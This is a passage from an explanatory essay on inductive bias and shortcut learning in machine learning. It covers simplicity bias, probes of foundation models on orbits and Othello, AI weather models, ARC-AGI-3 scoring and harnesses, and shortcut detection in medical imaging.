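or half of the three. A learner that chose the least plausible rule on purpose would do just as well. David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. In the loose paraphrase given by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, no learning algorithm can do better on average than another if any function could have generated the data.

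The usual reply is that real problems have structure and are not drawn evenly from all possible rules. If they were drawn evenly, the answer to each case would be like a separate coin toss, and neither people nor machines could learn from experience. The theorem is therefore not an argument against learning in general, but it does mean that no bias is good for every problem. A learner that prefers rules with fewer inputs will do well if the alarm's mute button is fake and badly if the button works. A model's predictions about unseen cases deserve trust only if its bias suits the problem, and its accuracy on the examples can't establish that.

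### A preference for simple rules

A programmer can supply an inductive bias by hand. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The program that won its first public contest searched through combinations of operations that its programmers had written, so it could find only rules that those operations can express. It solved about 20% of the private test puzzles. A neural network's bias is harder to see. It can come from the architecture (how the network's units are arranged), the training procedure, and any data the network learned from earlier.

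Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the part of a network's assumptions that is present before it has seen any data. Their networks had seven yes-or-no inputs, which gives 128 possible cases and 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible rules. They set a network's parameters at random and recorded its answers to all 128 cases, then repeated this 100 million times. If every rule had been equally likely, they would almost certainly not have seen any rule twice. Instead, some rules came up repeatedly, and these were the simple ones.

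To measure simplicity, they used a method related to file compression. A rule's answers form a list of 128 ones and zeros. The list for "always no" compresses to almost nothing, while a list without any pattern hardly compresses at all. The less a list compresses, the higher the rule's complexity, K. The probability that a random network computes a particular rule f falls exponentially with its complexity, roughly as

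P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b),

where a and b are constants.

The number of rules with complexity K grows at about 2^K, so almost every rule is complex, and a learner that chose evenly among all the rules would almost always end up with a complex one. When the network's probability of starting with any particular rule falls as 2^(−K), this cancels the growth in the number of rules, and the network is about as likely to start with a rule of low complexity as with one of high complexity.

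Next, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the cases and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit the training cases perfectly and differ only on the test cases. A learner that picked one at random did no better than chance, as the alarm example suggests. The networks did much better when the true rule was simple.

An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), had found the same preference in similar networks. But researchers had no way to change the strength of the preference much, so some other property of the networks could have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues found a way to weaken it in networks whose units use a function called tanh, by giving the random starting weights a wider spread. Networks with a spread of 8 made significantly more errors on simple rules than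 networks with a spread of 1. When the true rule was very complex, both kinds did badly.

Even the weaker preference made the simplest rules about 10^25 times as probable as the average rule. This was still too little to offset the number of complex rules, and training did not correct the problem. Changing the training procedure generally made little difference, which suggests that the bias in these small networks came mainly from the architecture and starting weights.

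This result helps explain why neural networks don't overfit as badly as the regressions in the previous section, even though they often have far more parameters than training examples and can represent nearly any rule. Mingard and colleagues gave learners 100 training cases and capped the complexity of the rules they could use. Raising the cap beyond the complexity of the true rule steadily increased the error of a learner that chose at random among the rules that fit. It hardly affected the error of a strongly biased network, because the network rarely arrived at the more complex rules even when they were available.

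The network with a strong preference for simple rules most often settled on a rule that was simpler than the true one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features, so this preference is one likely source of the shortcuts discussed in the next section. Mingard and colleagues set out to explain why large networks can generalise at all, and their work doesn't establish what a particular commercial model assumes. Such a model has far more than seven inputs and has learned from a great deal of earlier data.

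### Seeing which rule a model extends

A tester can find out what a trained model assumes by giving it a few examples that fit several rules, then asking about cases where those rules give different answers. With the alarm, the tester would ask about smoke when somebody has pressed mute. One answer could be luck, so the tester needs to repeat this with many small sets of examples.

Vafa and colleagues developed this idea into an "inductive bias probe". It tests how a model learns, unlike the probes described earlier, which read a model's activations. The researchers study foundation models, which learn from a large body of data and then adapt to new tasks, often through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset.

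In one of Vafa and colleagues' test problems, a marker moves along a line of five positions, always starting at the first. The model receives a sequence of moves (left, right or stay), so "right, right, left" and "right" both end at the second position. The researchers first trained models to predict the next move in these sequences. Then they gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a small number of labelled sequences, and recorded how it labelled other sequences. They repeated this with new random labels.

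A model that generalises from the marker's position should give the same label to two sequences that end at the same position, whatever labels it was fine-tuned on. When it is fine-tuned on many different sets of labels, it should also typically give different labels to sequences that end at different positions. Both properties need to be measured, because a model that always answered 0 would score perfectly on the first. Vafa and colleagues scaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

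They did the same with the board game Othello, where the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the arrangement of black and white tiles. The table compares three designs. The transformer is used in most language models, the LSTM is an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, and Mamba is a newer alternative to the transformer.

| Model | Line: same position | Line: different positions | Othello: same board | Othello: different boards |
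|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The first three rows show the effect of architecture, because all three models learned from the same sequences. On the line, the LSTM came much closer than the transformer to generalising from position. The last two rows show the effect of earlier training data. On the line, earlier training to predict moves nearly doubled the transformer's first score. In Othello, earlier training on 20 million games barely changed the first score and lowered the second.

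Yet all these models were good at the task they were trained on. The move they rated most likely was legal every time on the line and about 90% of the time in Othello. To find out how they did this without relying on the board, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write out the board from the list of moves. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. The model seems to have computed only as much of the board as it needed to find a legal move.

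That was enough for the task the models had been trained on, but it became a weakness when the task changed. When the models had to learn whether there were more black tiles than white, or which player had more tiles on the edge, those with better probe scores generally did better. So someone choosing a model to adapt to a new task could learn something from the probe that the model's existing accuracy doesn't show.

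### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The best-known result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits accurately enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law that also applies to much else. The force between a planet and the sun is

F = G × m1 × m2 / r²,

where m1 and m2 are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

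Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the coordinates of the sun and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, first in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples, but its predictions were poor.

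To see what rule the model had extended instead of Newton's law, the researchers fine-tuned it on the forces in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Searches on five separate samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m1)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law in every sample.

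This comparison is less fair than it looks because the comparison model received the planet's mass, m1, and the transformer did not. The transformer received coordinates but no masses, and it had almost no way to infer m1 from them. Two objects of different mass follow the same orbit around the sun if they start from the same place with the same velocity, provided both are much lighter than the sun, and the simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another. Tiny movements of the sun might have revealed m1, but the coordinates were probably too coarse to show them. Without m1, even a model that had learned Newton's law perfectly could not have calculated the force for a new solar system.

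However, the missing mass does not easily explain all of the results. Three of the five formulas omit the distance r, which the transformer could compute from the coordinates. The line and Othello results don't have this problem, because the list of moves fully determines the position or the board. The orbit results alone would be weaker evidence than their association with Newton and Kepler suggests, but together the experiments give good evidence that a model can predict a sequence accurately without a bias towards the rules that produced it.

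A designer who knows the right bias can sometimes build it into a model, but this requires knowing much of the answer in advance. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers built Newton's laws of motion into a network's architecture, trained the network on orbits and recovered the law of gravitation.

Another approach is to train the bias into the model. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, started from a Bayesian model with an explicit prior about which patterns are likely. Such models can learn from a few examples, as people do, but are usually too restrictive to use on ordinary text. Neural networks can learn from ordinary text but need many more examples than people get. McCoy and Griffiths generated many small artificial languages from this prior and trained a network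 to learn each one quickly, so that its starting parameters came to reflect the prior.

The resulting network learned new formal patterns from a few examples, as the Bayesian model does. It could also learn aspects of English grammar from ordinary text, and it outperformed a standard network on recursion, in which phrases contain other phrases of the same kind. The apparent general difference between people and neural networks in how many examples they need is therefore partly a difference in their starting assumptions. The heuristic in the previous section similarly supplied the starting weights for a regression.

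### Storms and bird names

A weather model may receive every measurement it needs and still lack examples of the situation it has to predict. AI weather models learn from decades of records how the atmosphere changes over a few hours. Conventional models calculate this change from the equations of physics, which hold for both mild and violent storms. To predict a storm unlike those on record, an AI model has to extend whatever pattern it found in them.

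Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing strong tropical cyclones from a model's training records. The model then failed to forecast the strongest cyclones accurately, although it forecast ordinary weather about as well as a version trained on all the records. What it had learned from weaker storms did not extend to stronger ones. Versions missing only one ocean's strong cyclones kept some skill at forecasting them there, so the model could apply what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

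Its overall accuracy would not have revealed this gap, because strong cyclones make up so little of the world's weather. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) describes a similar but unintended gap. Pangu-Weather, a Chinese AI model, predicted the paths of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than conventional models overall, but worse for the few that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

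AI models can still forecast cyclones well in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. Both of the AI models it classes as operational outperformed the main European physics-based system, and by a larger margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. Those models give a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, and their training records included severe storms. Sun and colleagues tested how a model handles a storm stronger than any it has learned from, which is a narrower question that good average performance over 178 cyclones does not settle.

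Unlike the weather model, which generalized too little from its training, language models can generalize much too far from a few examples. Jan Betley and colleagues described several cases in "Weird Generalization" (December 2025). In one, they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. In conversations unrelated to birds, the model then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by citing the telegraph as a recent invention.

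The fine-tuning examples contain only questions about birds, so they fit at least two rules. One is to use old names for birds, and the other is to answer any question as a person of that period would. The model can probably arrive at the broader rule because old bird names appeared alongside other old-fashioned things in its earlier training text. The broader rule may even be simpler by the standards of the previous subsections, since it needs no exception for other subjects. A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only on birds would find nothing wrong with it.

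### Learning unfamiliar games

With alarms, orbits and bird names, the learner has only the examples somebody else chose. A learner that can act can also try a case that would distinguish between two rules. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple computer games, measures how well AI systems do this compared with people.

In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and draw only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the organisers kept only the games that at least two of them completed. The often-repeated figure that humans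 can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people completed each game, not that every person can solve every game.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, the organisers rank the people who completed it by the number of actions they used and take the middle one as the baseline. (If an even number completed it, they take the slower of the middle two.) If the baseline is h actions and the AI system completes the level in a actions, its score for the level is

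(h / a)²,

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A system that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore gets 25%, not 50%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a game with five levels. A system that matched the baseline on the first four levels and failed the last would get (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 67%.

To limit costs, the organisers stop a system once it has used five times the human median on a level. Completing a level just before that point earns about (1/5)², or 4%. Leading models therefore scored 0.5% or less at the benchmark's release in March 2026 mainly because they rarely completed levels, not because they completed them slowly.

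A score of 100% is also more than a typical person gets. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. Some testers never finished a game, and the squared ratio lowers the score of anyone slower than the baseline.

### What the harness lets a model remember

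An AI system's score also depends on its harness, the program that shows the model each new frame, passes on its moves and decides how much of the earlier play it can see. OpenAI examined this in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see a record of its moves and the brief notes that went with them, but the harness dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long.

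When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the lost history with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the explanation is plausible, because even a player who learns well has to relearn the game each turn if she forgets her conclusions after every move.

ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on 55 games that the public has not seen.

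| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning before each move mattered a great deal under the Standard harness, presumably because the model had to reconstruct what it had lost, but hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two models released within months of each other.

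A harness can also contain human knowledge about the games, which is why the official leaderboard excludes harnesses built for the benchmark. In the Foundation's paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed while looking at a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The harness gave the model a bias that helped in some games but not in others, much as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

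### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize also compared the number of actions GPT-6 Astra used with the human baseline, under the Provider Adapter harness and at maximum effort. Astra used fewer actions on 96.0% of the levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is fairly demanding because it leaves out people who failed the level. On this measure, Astra needed less experience of a new game than people did. ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems would still need much more exploration than people even once they could complete the games.

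Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so Astra could reason at length between moves without lowering its score. The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, whereas each game that a human tester attempted cost about $13 in fees. The action count also leaves out what people had already learned from years of experience with objects and games, and what the model had learned from its training data.

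That earlier data matters because a model that has practised on similar puzzles can learn much more from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its earlier benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on puzzles from the series, the prompt gave each grid as numbers without explaining which colour each number stood for, yet the model named the right colours in its reasoning. The organisers therefore made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. This makes it hard to prepare for a particular game, but developers could still train a model on many invented games of the same general kind. As with the two-hop questions, outsiders can't check whether this has happened for most commercial models.

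Matching people's efficiency also does not mean that a model learns the way they do. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) makes this point about ARC-AGI-3's score and about comparisons of the order in which people and models make moves. Two players can take similar paths through a game without having learned the same concepts or revised the same hypotheses.

Astra's notes give some idea of what it learned. They record where objects are, what each control does and which steps remain, in a compact notation Astra made up as it played. ARC Prize interprets the notes as a model of the game's rules. Unlike Claude's explanation of its addition, the notes came before the moves they concern, and under the Standard harness Astra depended on them to remember what it had worked out.

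In a separate test, Astra could write and run programs, which the human testers could not. In a maze game, it began with a program to find its way, then added one to fight guards, another to predict their patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra could detect that a rule had failed and replace it during the game, whereas the transformer that predicted orbits had to extend whatever it had learned from a fixed set of examples. The transformer's force predictions fit a different formula in each sample.

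The games also make this kind of learning easier because the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One well-chosen test can therefore eliminate every rule that predicted a different result. A doctor who sees one patient recover after a treatment can't eliminate much, because the patient might have recovered anyway.

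## Telling a shortcut from a sound inference

A preference for simple rules can mislead a learner when a simple rule holds in the training data only because of how the data were collected. Animals have the same problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle colour differences, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared.

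Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Their example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which were smaller, appeared in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels to tell them apart, and it learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape.

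The researchers classify rules by the tests they pass.

| Kind of rule | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Pictures from changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution ("star" if any pixel is white) | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitting rule | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut (location) | works | works | fails |
| Intended rule (shape) | works | works | works |

The middle column shows the usual test in machine learning, in which developers hold back a random part of their data. It detects overfitting but can't detect a shortcut, because the held-back pictures have the same arrangement as the others. Somebody also has to decide which rule is intended. Most people would say shape, but a rule based on location fits the training pictures equally well.

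### When a proxy becomes a shortcut

Shortcuts and many sound inferences both rely on proxies. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token that staff place in the picture, and it combined this with the rate of pneumonia there. This is a reasonable use of evidence within the original hospitals. The hospital is a relevant input by the definition in the first section, since learning it changes the probability of pneumonia. At a new hospital, the model has no such rate to use, and it has learned little about what pneumonia looks like.

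A proxy can also fail within a single hospital. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, mentions models that used chest drains as a proxy for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors insert these drains to treat the condition. A model that detects drains could work well for counting past cases in an archive, but it would be useless for finding undiagnosed cases, because those patients don't have drains yet.

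Whether a proxy is a shortcut depends on where and why someone will use the model. A proxy that the disease produces, such as a shadow on the lung, is usually more dependable than one that comes from treatment or from how staff take images, because procedures vary more between hospitals than a disease's effects do.

### Background and shape

Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels in photographs. In training, the background (grass or sand) indicates the right animal in 95% of pictures. The visible shape indicates it in only 90%, because some animals are partly hidden. Errors in the two cues are independent. The model is then used in a place where the background indicates the right animal in only 10% of pictures, while the shape is as reliable as before. The table shows how 1,000 pictures would divide in each setting.

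| What points to the right animal | Training | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Background and shape | 855 | 90 |
| Background only | 95 | 10 |
| Shape only | 45 | 810 |
| Neither | 5 | 90 |

If training rewards only accuracy, the learner should choose the background, which is right 950 times, over the shape, which is right 900 times. Using both would not improve accuracy, because when they disagree, the background is right 95 times and the shape 45 times. In the new setting, the background rule scores 10%, while the shape rule still scores 90%.

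Training usually scores neural networks on the probabilities they assign, and using the shape improves those probabilities. A well-trained model would assign its answer a probability of 99% when background and shape agree (855 of 860) and 68% when they disagree (95 of 140). But it would still follow the background in every disagreement, so it too would score 10% in the new setting. When background and shape agreed in that setting, it would still assign 99% but be right only half the time (90 of 180).

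The background rule is better wherever the background is right more than 90% of the time. Someone who will use the model only on more pictures from the same farms should prefer it. Nothing in the training data can show that later pictures will be different, so no amount of similar data would lead the learner to choose the shape.

### Why training favours the easy feature

In that example, the background is the better predictor. Networks can also rely on a weaker predictor if it is easier to extract. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error. An easy feature reduces the error early, which leaves less error to drive the learning of other features. Researchers call this gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) argues that it is a leading cause of networks learning some features at the expense of others.

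Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculate its size for a simple case. A core feature always gives the correct label, and an easier feature, which they call spurious, agrees with the label in a fraction λ of cases. Once the network has learned only the easier feature, its best prediction gives the label suggested by that feature a probability of λ. In the fraction λ of cases where this label is correct, the prediction falls short of certainty by 1 − λ. In the remaining 1 − λ, it falls short by λ. The average shortfall is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 1/2 for a network that has learned nothing. The pressure to learn the core feature is therefore

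4λ(1 − λ)

times what it would have been without the easier feature. With λ at 95%, it falls to 19% of its original strength, and at 99% to about 4%.

In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, this slowed learning but did not stop it. With unlimited new examples, their small networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when λ was 99%. An easier feature slowed them even if it was nearly as complex as the core one. When the number of examples was limited, slower learning worsened results on cases where the two features conflicted. When λ was high, the networks retained the easier feature after learning the core one.

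The calculation assumes that the core feature always predicts the correct label. Longer training wouldn't fix the model that tells cows from camels, because in its training data the background predicts the animal better than its shape does.

### Varying how predictive and how available a feature is

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two influences on what a network learns, a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) and its availability (how easy it is to extract). They made artificial data with two features, each a number whose sign usually matched the label. The core feature was right 90% of the time. The potential shortcut was right no more often, but it could be much stronger in the input, which made it more available.

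After training on 3,200 examples, each network classified 900 cases that covered all combinations of the two features. Hermann and colleagues measured how much more closely its answers followed the shortcut than the core feature, and called this difference its reliance on the shortcut. Because the features varied together, even an ideal classifier would rely on the shortcut to some extent, so they calculated

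shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best possible classifier.

When the features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive, for example when it was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature. One network had a bias of 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. The bias increased with the number of layers and was smaller in networks that only add up weighted inputs.

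Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for the trade-off in a very wide network with one hidden layer. If a is a feature's strength in the input and μ is a number that increases with its predictivity, the network relies more on the feature with the larger a × μ. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. The network would therefore rely more on the less predictive feature once that feature was about 1.24 times as strong as the other. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only which feature the network relies on more, not by how much, so 1.24 shouldn't be read as a threshold for real networks.

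Hermann and colleagues found similar results with real pictures. They trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, to classify birds against different backgrounds. The bird matched the label in 99% of the training pictures. As they made the background more predictive of the label, the network's accuracy fell on test pictures where the background matched the wrong label. It fell much further than the best possible classifier's accuracy would have. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy on these pictures.

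Later work suggests that susceptibility to shortcuts also depends on the type of network, though not in a simple way. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) gave small networks five easy features that were each right 60% of the time and a harder one that was always right. Each feature was a string of ones and zeros whose value depended on whether a hidden half of the string had an odd or even number of ones. With 8,000 examples, a plain network and a transformer both fitted about 99.9% of the training data, but in most cases neither learned to use the perfect feature properly when it was ten or more digits long. When the easy features had only two digits, both networks failed when the perfect feature reached fourteen digits.

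With an unlimited supply of new examples, the plain network improved, while the transformer often did worse. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so Paren doesn't present this as a direct comparison. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted shortcuts in images for *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*. They found that convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, partly resisted the shortcuts if they learned in small steps. Vision transformers made almost no use of the genuine features.

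### Knees, alloys and leg arteries

In a well-known 2024 demonstration, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained models on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The models were surprisingly accurate, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, although *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls the accuracy for refried beans only moderate. Knees contain no record of a person's diet, but X-rays differ between clinics and machines, and a model could also tell which year they were taken. Diet presumably varies with some of these things too, so the predictions could be better than chance for patients in that collection without revealing anything about knees.

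In that study, the target was absurd, so nobody could mistake the result for a medical discovery. Shortcuts are harder to detect when the prediction is plausible. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* reports an October 2026 study by Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University. Two networks estimated how much of a titanium alloy was in each of two crystal forms, using the pattern X-rays make when they scatter off it. One network had first learned from ordinary photographs, and the other had also learned from simulated X-ray patterns. Both then trained on the same 250 real measurements and had similarly high accuracy in conventional tests.

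Further tests showed that the first network relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the second used the Bragg reflections, the peaks that the crystal structure produces. The simulations seem to have given the second network a more suitable inductive bias than 250 measurements could provide. Measuring ordinary accuracy could not show this difference.

*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves, which can show how much oxygen the blood carries. The researchers had calf images from 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease. The images came from two machines of the same model.

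The researchers first checked whether a network could tell which machine had made an image. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random image from one group than to a random image from the other. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The network's AUROC was 1.0, even after the researchers corrected the images for known faults such as broken sensors. With patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, its AUROC was still 0.98 with all the wavelengths of light, and 0.74 with only one. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

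The researchers then trained disease classifiers on samples of people in which illness and imaging machine were linked to different degrees. They measured the link with φ, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 or −1 when one machine images only ill people and the other only healthy ones. If each machine images half the people and half the people are ill, a φ of 0.5 or −0.5 means that 75% of the people on one machine are ill and 25% on the other.

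A classifier trained with a link of that strength did well when the test data had the same link or a stronger one. Its AUROC fell steadily as the link in the test data weakened and then reversed, because it tended to call people ill if they had been on one machine and healthy if they had been on the other. A classifier trained without the link performed about equally well on every test set. Some bias was evident at a φ of 0.25, which in the balanced case means that 62.5% of people on one machine were ill, compared with 37.5% on the other. With a perfect link, the classifier's answers depended only on the machine.

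A hospital could easily produce a link of that size by accident, for example by using one machine in a specialist ward. But the two machines in this study were different versions of the same model, so two machines of the same version might be harder to tell apart.

### Tests for shortcuts

The most direct test is to try the model on data from a place that contributed nothing to its training, as with the pneumonia model. This can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. But accuracy can also fall because the new patients are harder to diagnose, and it can stay high because the same shortcut works in the new place, as it would if cows stood on grass at the new farm too.

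When testers suspect a particular shortcut, they can weaken or reverse its link with the label, as Bender and colleagues did. They can also report accuracy separately for each combination of shortcut and label. In the training pictures of cows and camels, the background rule scores 100% when the background points to the right animal and 0% when it doesn't, a difference that the overall 95% conceals. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, point out that this needs enough cases in every group and a record of which group each case belongs to. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's posture.)

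Testers can also make a counterfactual edit, such as moving the same cow from grass to sand. Pathak and colleagues note that realistic edits take a lot of work and can miss subtler shortcuts. An editor can replace grass with sand, but would have trouble removing a machine's signature that is present in patches of the image 3 millimetres wide.

Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to an answer, are less reliable. They were informative in Bender and colleagues' study, where models trained with stronger links gave more weight to areas above the skin, which can't contain signs of disease. *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images and measured the effect on accuracy. For chest X-rays, this test gave strong evidence of shortcuts. For eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, it gave none, and a heatmap could highlight the correct region even if the model was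 using the wrong feature within it.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that, by default, researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its results equally well. This rule is sensible for interpreting high scores, including those that models get on image questions without the images, but it doesn't prove that a model used the shortcut.

### What the remedies achieve

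One remedy is to remove the shortcut from the input. Pathak and colleagues describe a case in which covering everything outside the lungs improved the detection of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Bender and colleagues corrected five kinds of difference between their machines. A measure of how strongly the images depended on the machine fell from 0.440 to 0.189, while the same measure for disease hardly changed (from 0.045 to 0.043). But a network could still identify the machine perfectly after the corrections.

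Rebalancing leaves the shortcut in the input and removes its link with the label. It worked for Bender and colleagues, whose balanced classifier showed no major difference between the machines, but they had to leave people out to balance the data. In the example with cows and camels, the background suggests the wrong animal in only 50 of the 1,000 training pictures. To make it suggest the right animal half the time, a developer could keep those 50 and 50 of the others, discarding 90% of the data. Bender and colleagues warn that discarding data can make predictions noisier when data are already scarce.

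Worst-group training keeps all the data but scores a model by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The background rule scores 0% on pictures with misleading backgrounds, while the shape rule scores 90% in both groups, so training favours the shape rule. Like rebalancing, this method requires a record of every picture's background.

A method called Just Train Twice tries to avoid that requirement. It trains a first model briefly, assumes that the shortcut fails in the cases this model gets wrong, and gives those cases more weight when training a second model. Qiu and colleagues found that it could identify the right cases when the shortcut was much simpler than the core feature. When the two were closer in difficulty, the network learned both at once, and its early mistakes were a poor guide to where the shortcut failed. The overlap between the cases the method selected and the correct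 ones (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) stayed below 50%, and accuracy on the worst group did not improve. Qiu and colleagues argue that the standard test datasets make such methods look better than they are, because those datasets contain unusually easy shortcuts.

Retraining only the last layer takes less computation than retraining the whole network, and the balanced set of examples it uses can be small. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, this consistently improved accuracy on the worst group, mainly by reducing the weight of the units that had learned the shortcut. The method depends on the earlier layers having learned the core feature. They may not have learned it if the shortcut was always right in training or the network was too small to learn both.

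### No complete list of shortcuts

Most of these tests and remedies start from a suspected shortcut, and nobody can list every shortcut in advance. Dartmouth Health says that attempts to remove the shortcuts from the knee X-rays were only marginally successful, because a model that could no longer use one pattern learned another it had previously ignored. Bender and colleagues corrected the faults they knew about, and the network still identified the machine from whatever remained. So a model that passes every available test may still depend on a shortcut that no test covers.

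This is a strong objection to any claim that a model is free of shortcuts, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that a model is suitable for a particular use. The balanced classifier in Bender and colleagues' study still carried information about the machine in its early layers, but this seemed to have little effect on its answers. A developer therefore needs to worry mainly about features whose link with the label will change between training and use, and can predict some of those by knowing where the model will be used.

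Some safeguards also work without anyone having to identify the shortcut. Bender and colleagues suggest collecting data from many machines under varied conditions, so that no single machine's signature predicts much. Geirhos and colleagues caution that making a dataset larger doesn't by itself remove its shortcuts. A million pictures of cows on grass would still encourage a model to rely on the background, while a few hundred from farms, beaches and car parks would weaken the link between background and label, even if the photographer had never thought about backgrounds. Each label needs this variety, because if all the camels were still on sand, sand would remain a good predictor of the camel label.

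New shortcuts can also appear on a single machine, because sensors wear out and engineers update the software. If a clinic images its healthy volunteers first and its patients a year later, a model can use the effects of sensor wear on the images as a proxy for disease.

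## Checking whether a model notices a missing input

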